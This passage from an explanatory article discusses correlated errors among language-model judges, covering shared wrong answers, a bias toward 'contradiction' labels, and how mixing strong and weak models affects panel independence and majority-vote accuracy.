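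All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. Difficult items explained only a small part of the overlap in the models' errors. On the items that every model got wrong, half of the confusions came from answering "contradiction" too often, and adding more judges of this kind would not remove that bias.

Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for the finding that, on some benchmarks, models agree on wrong answers 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of automated judge. The paper lists several possible causes that its data cannot separate, including overly literal reading and conventions that nobody had explained to the judges. Some shared "errors" may therefore reflect a flaw in the instructions or the human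 labels.

Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent than mixing models from different companies does. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had an average correlation of 0.07 with those of small open models, compared with about 0.4 among the leading models themselves. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for three leading models alone. In labelling units, a small model may be most useful for flagging cases where it disagrees with a larger one, so that people can check them.
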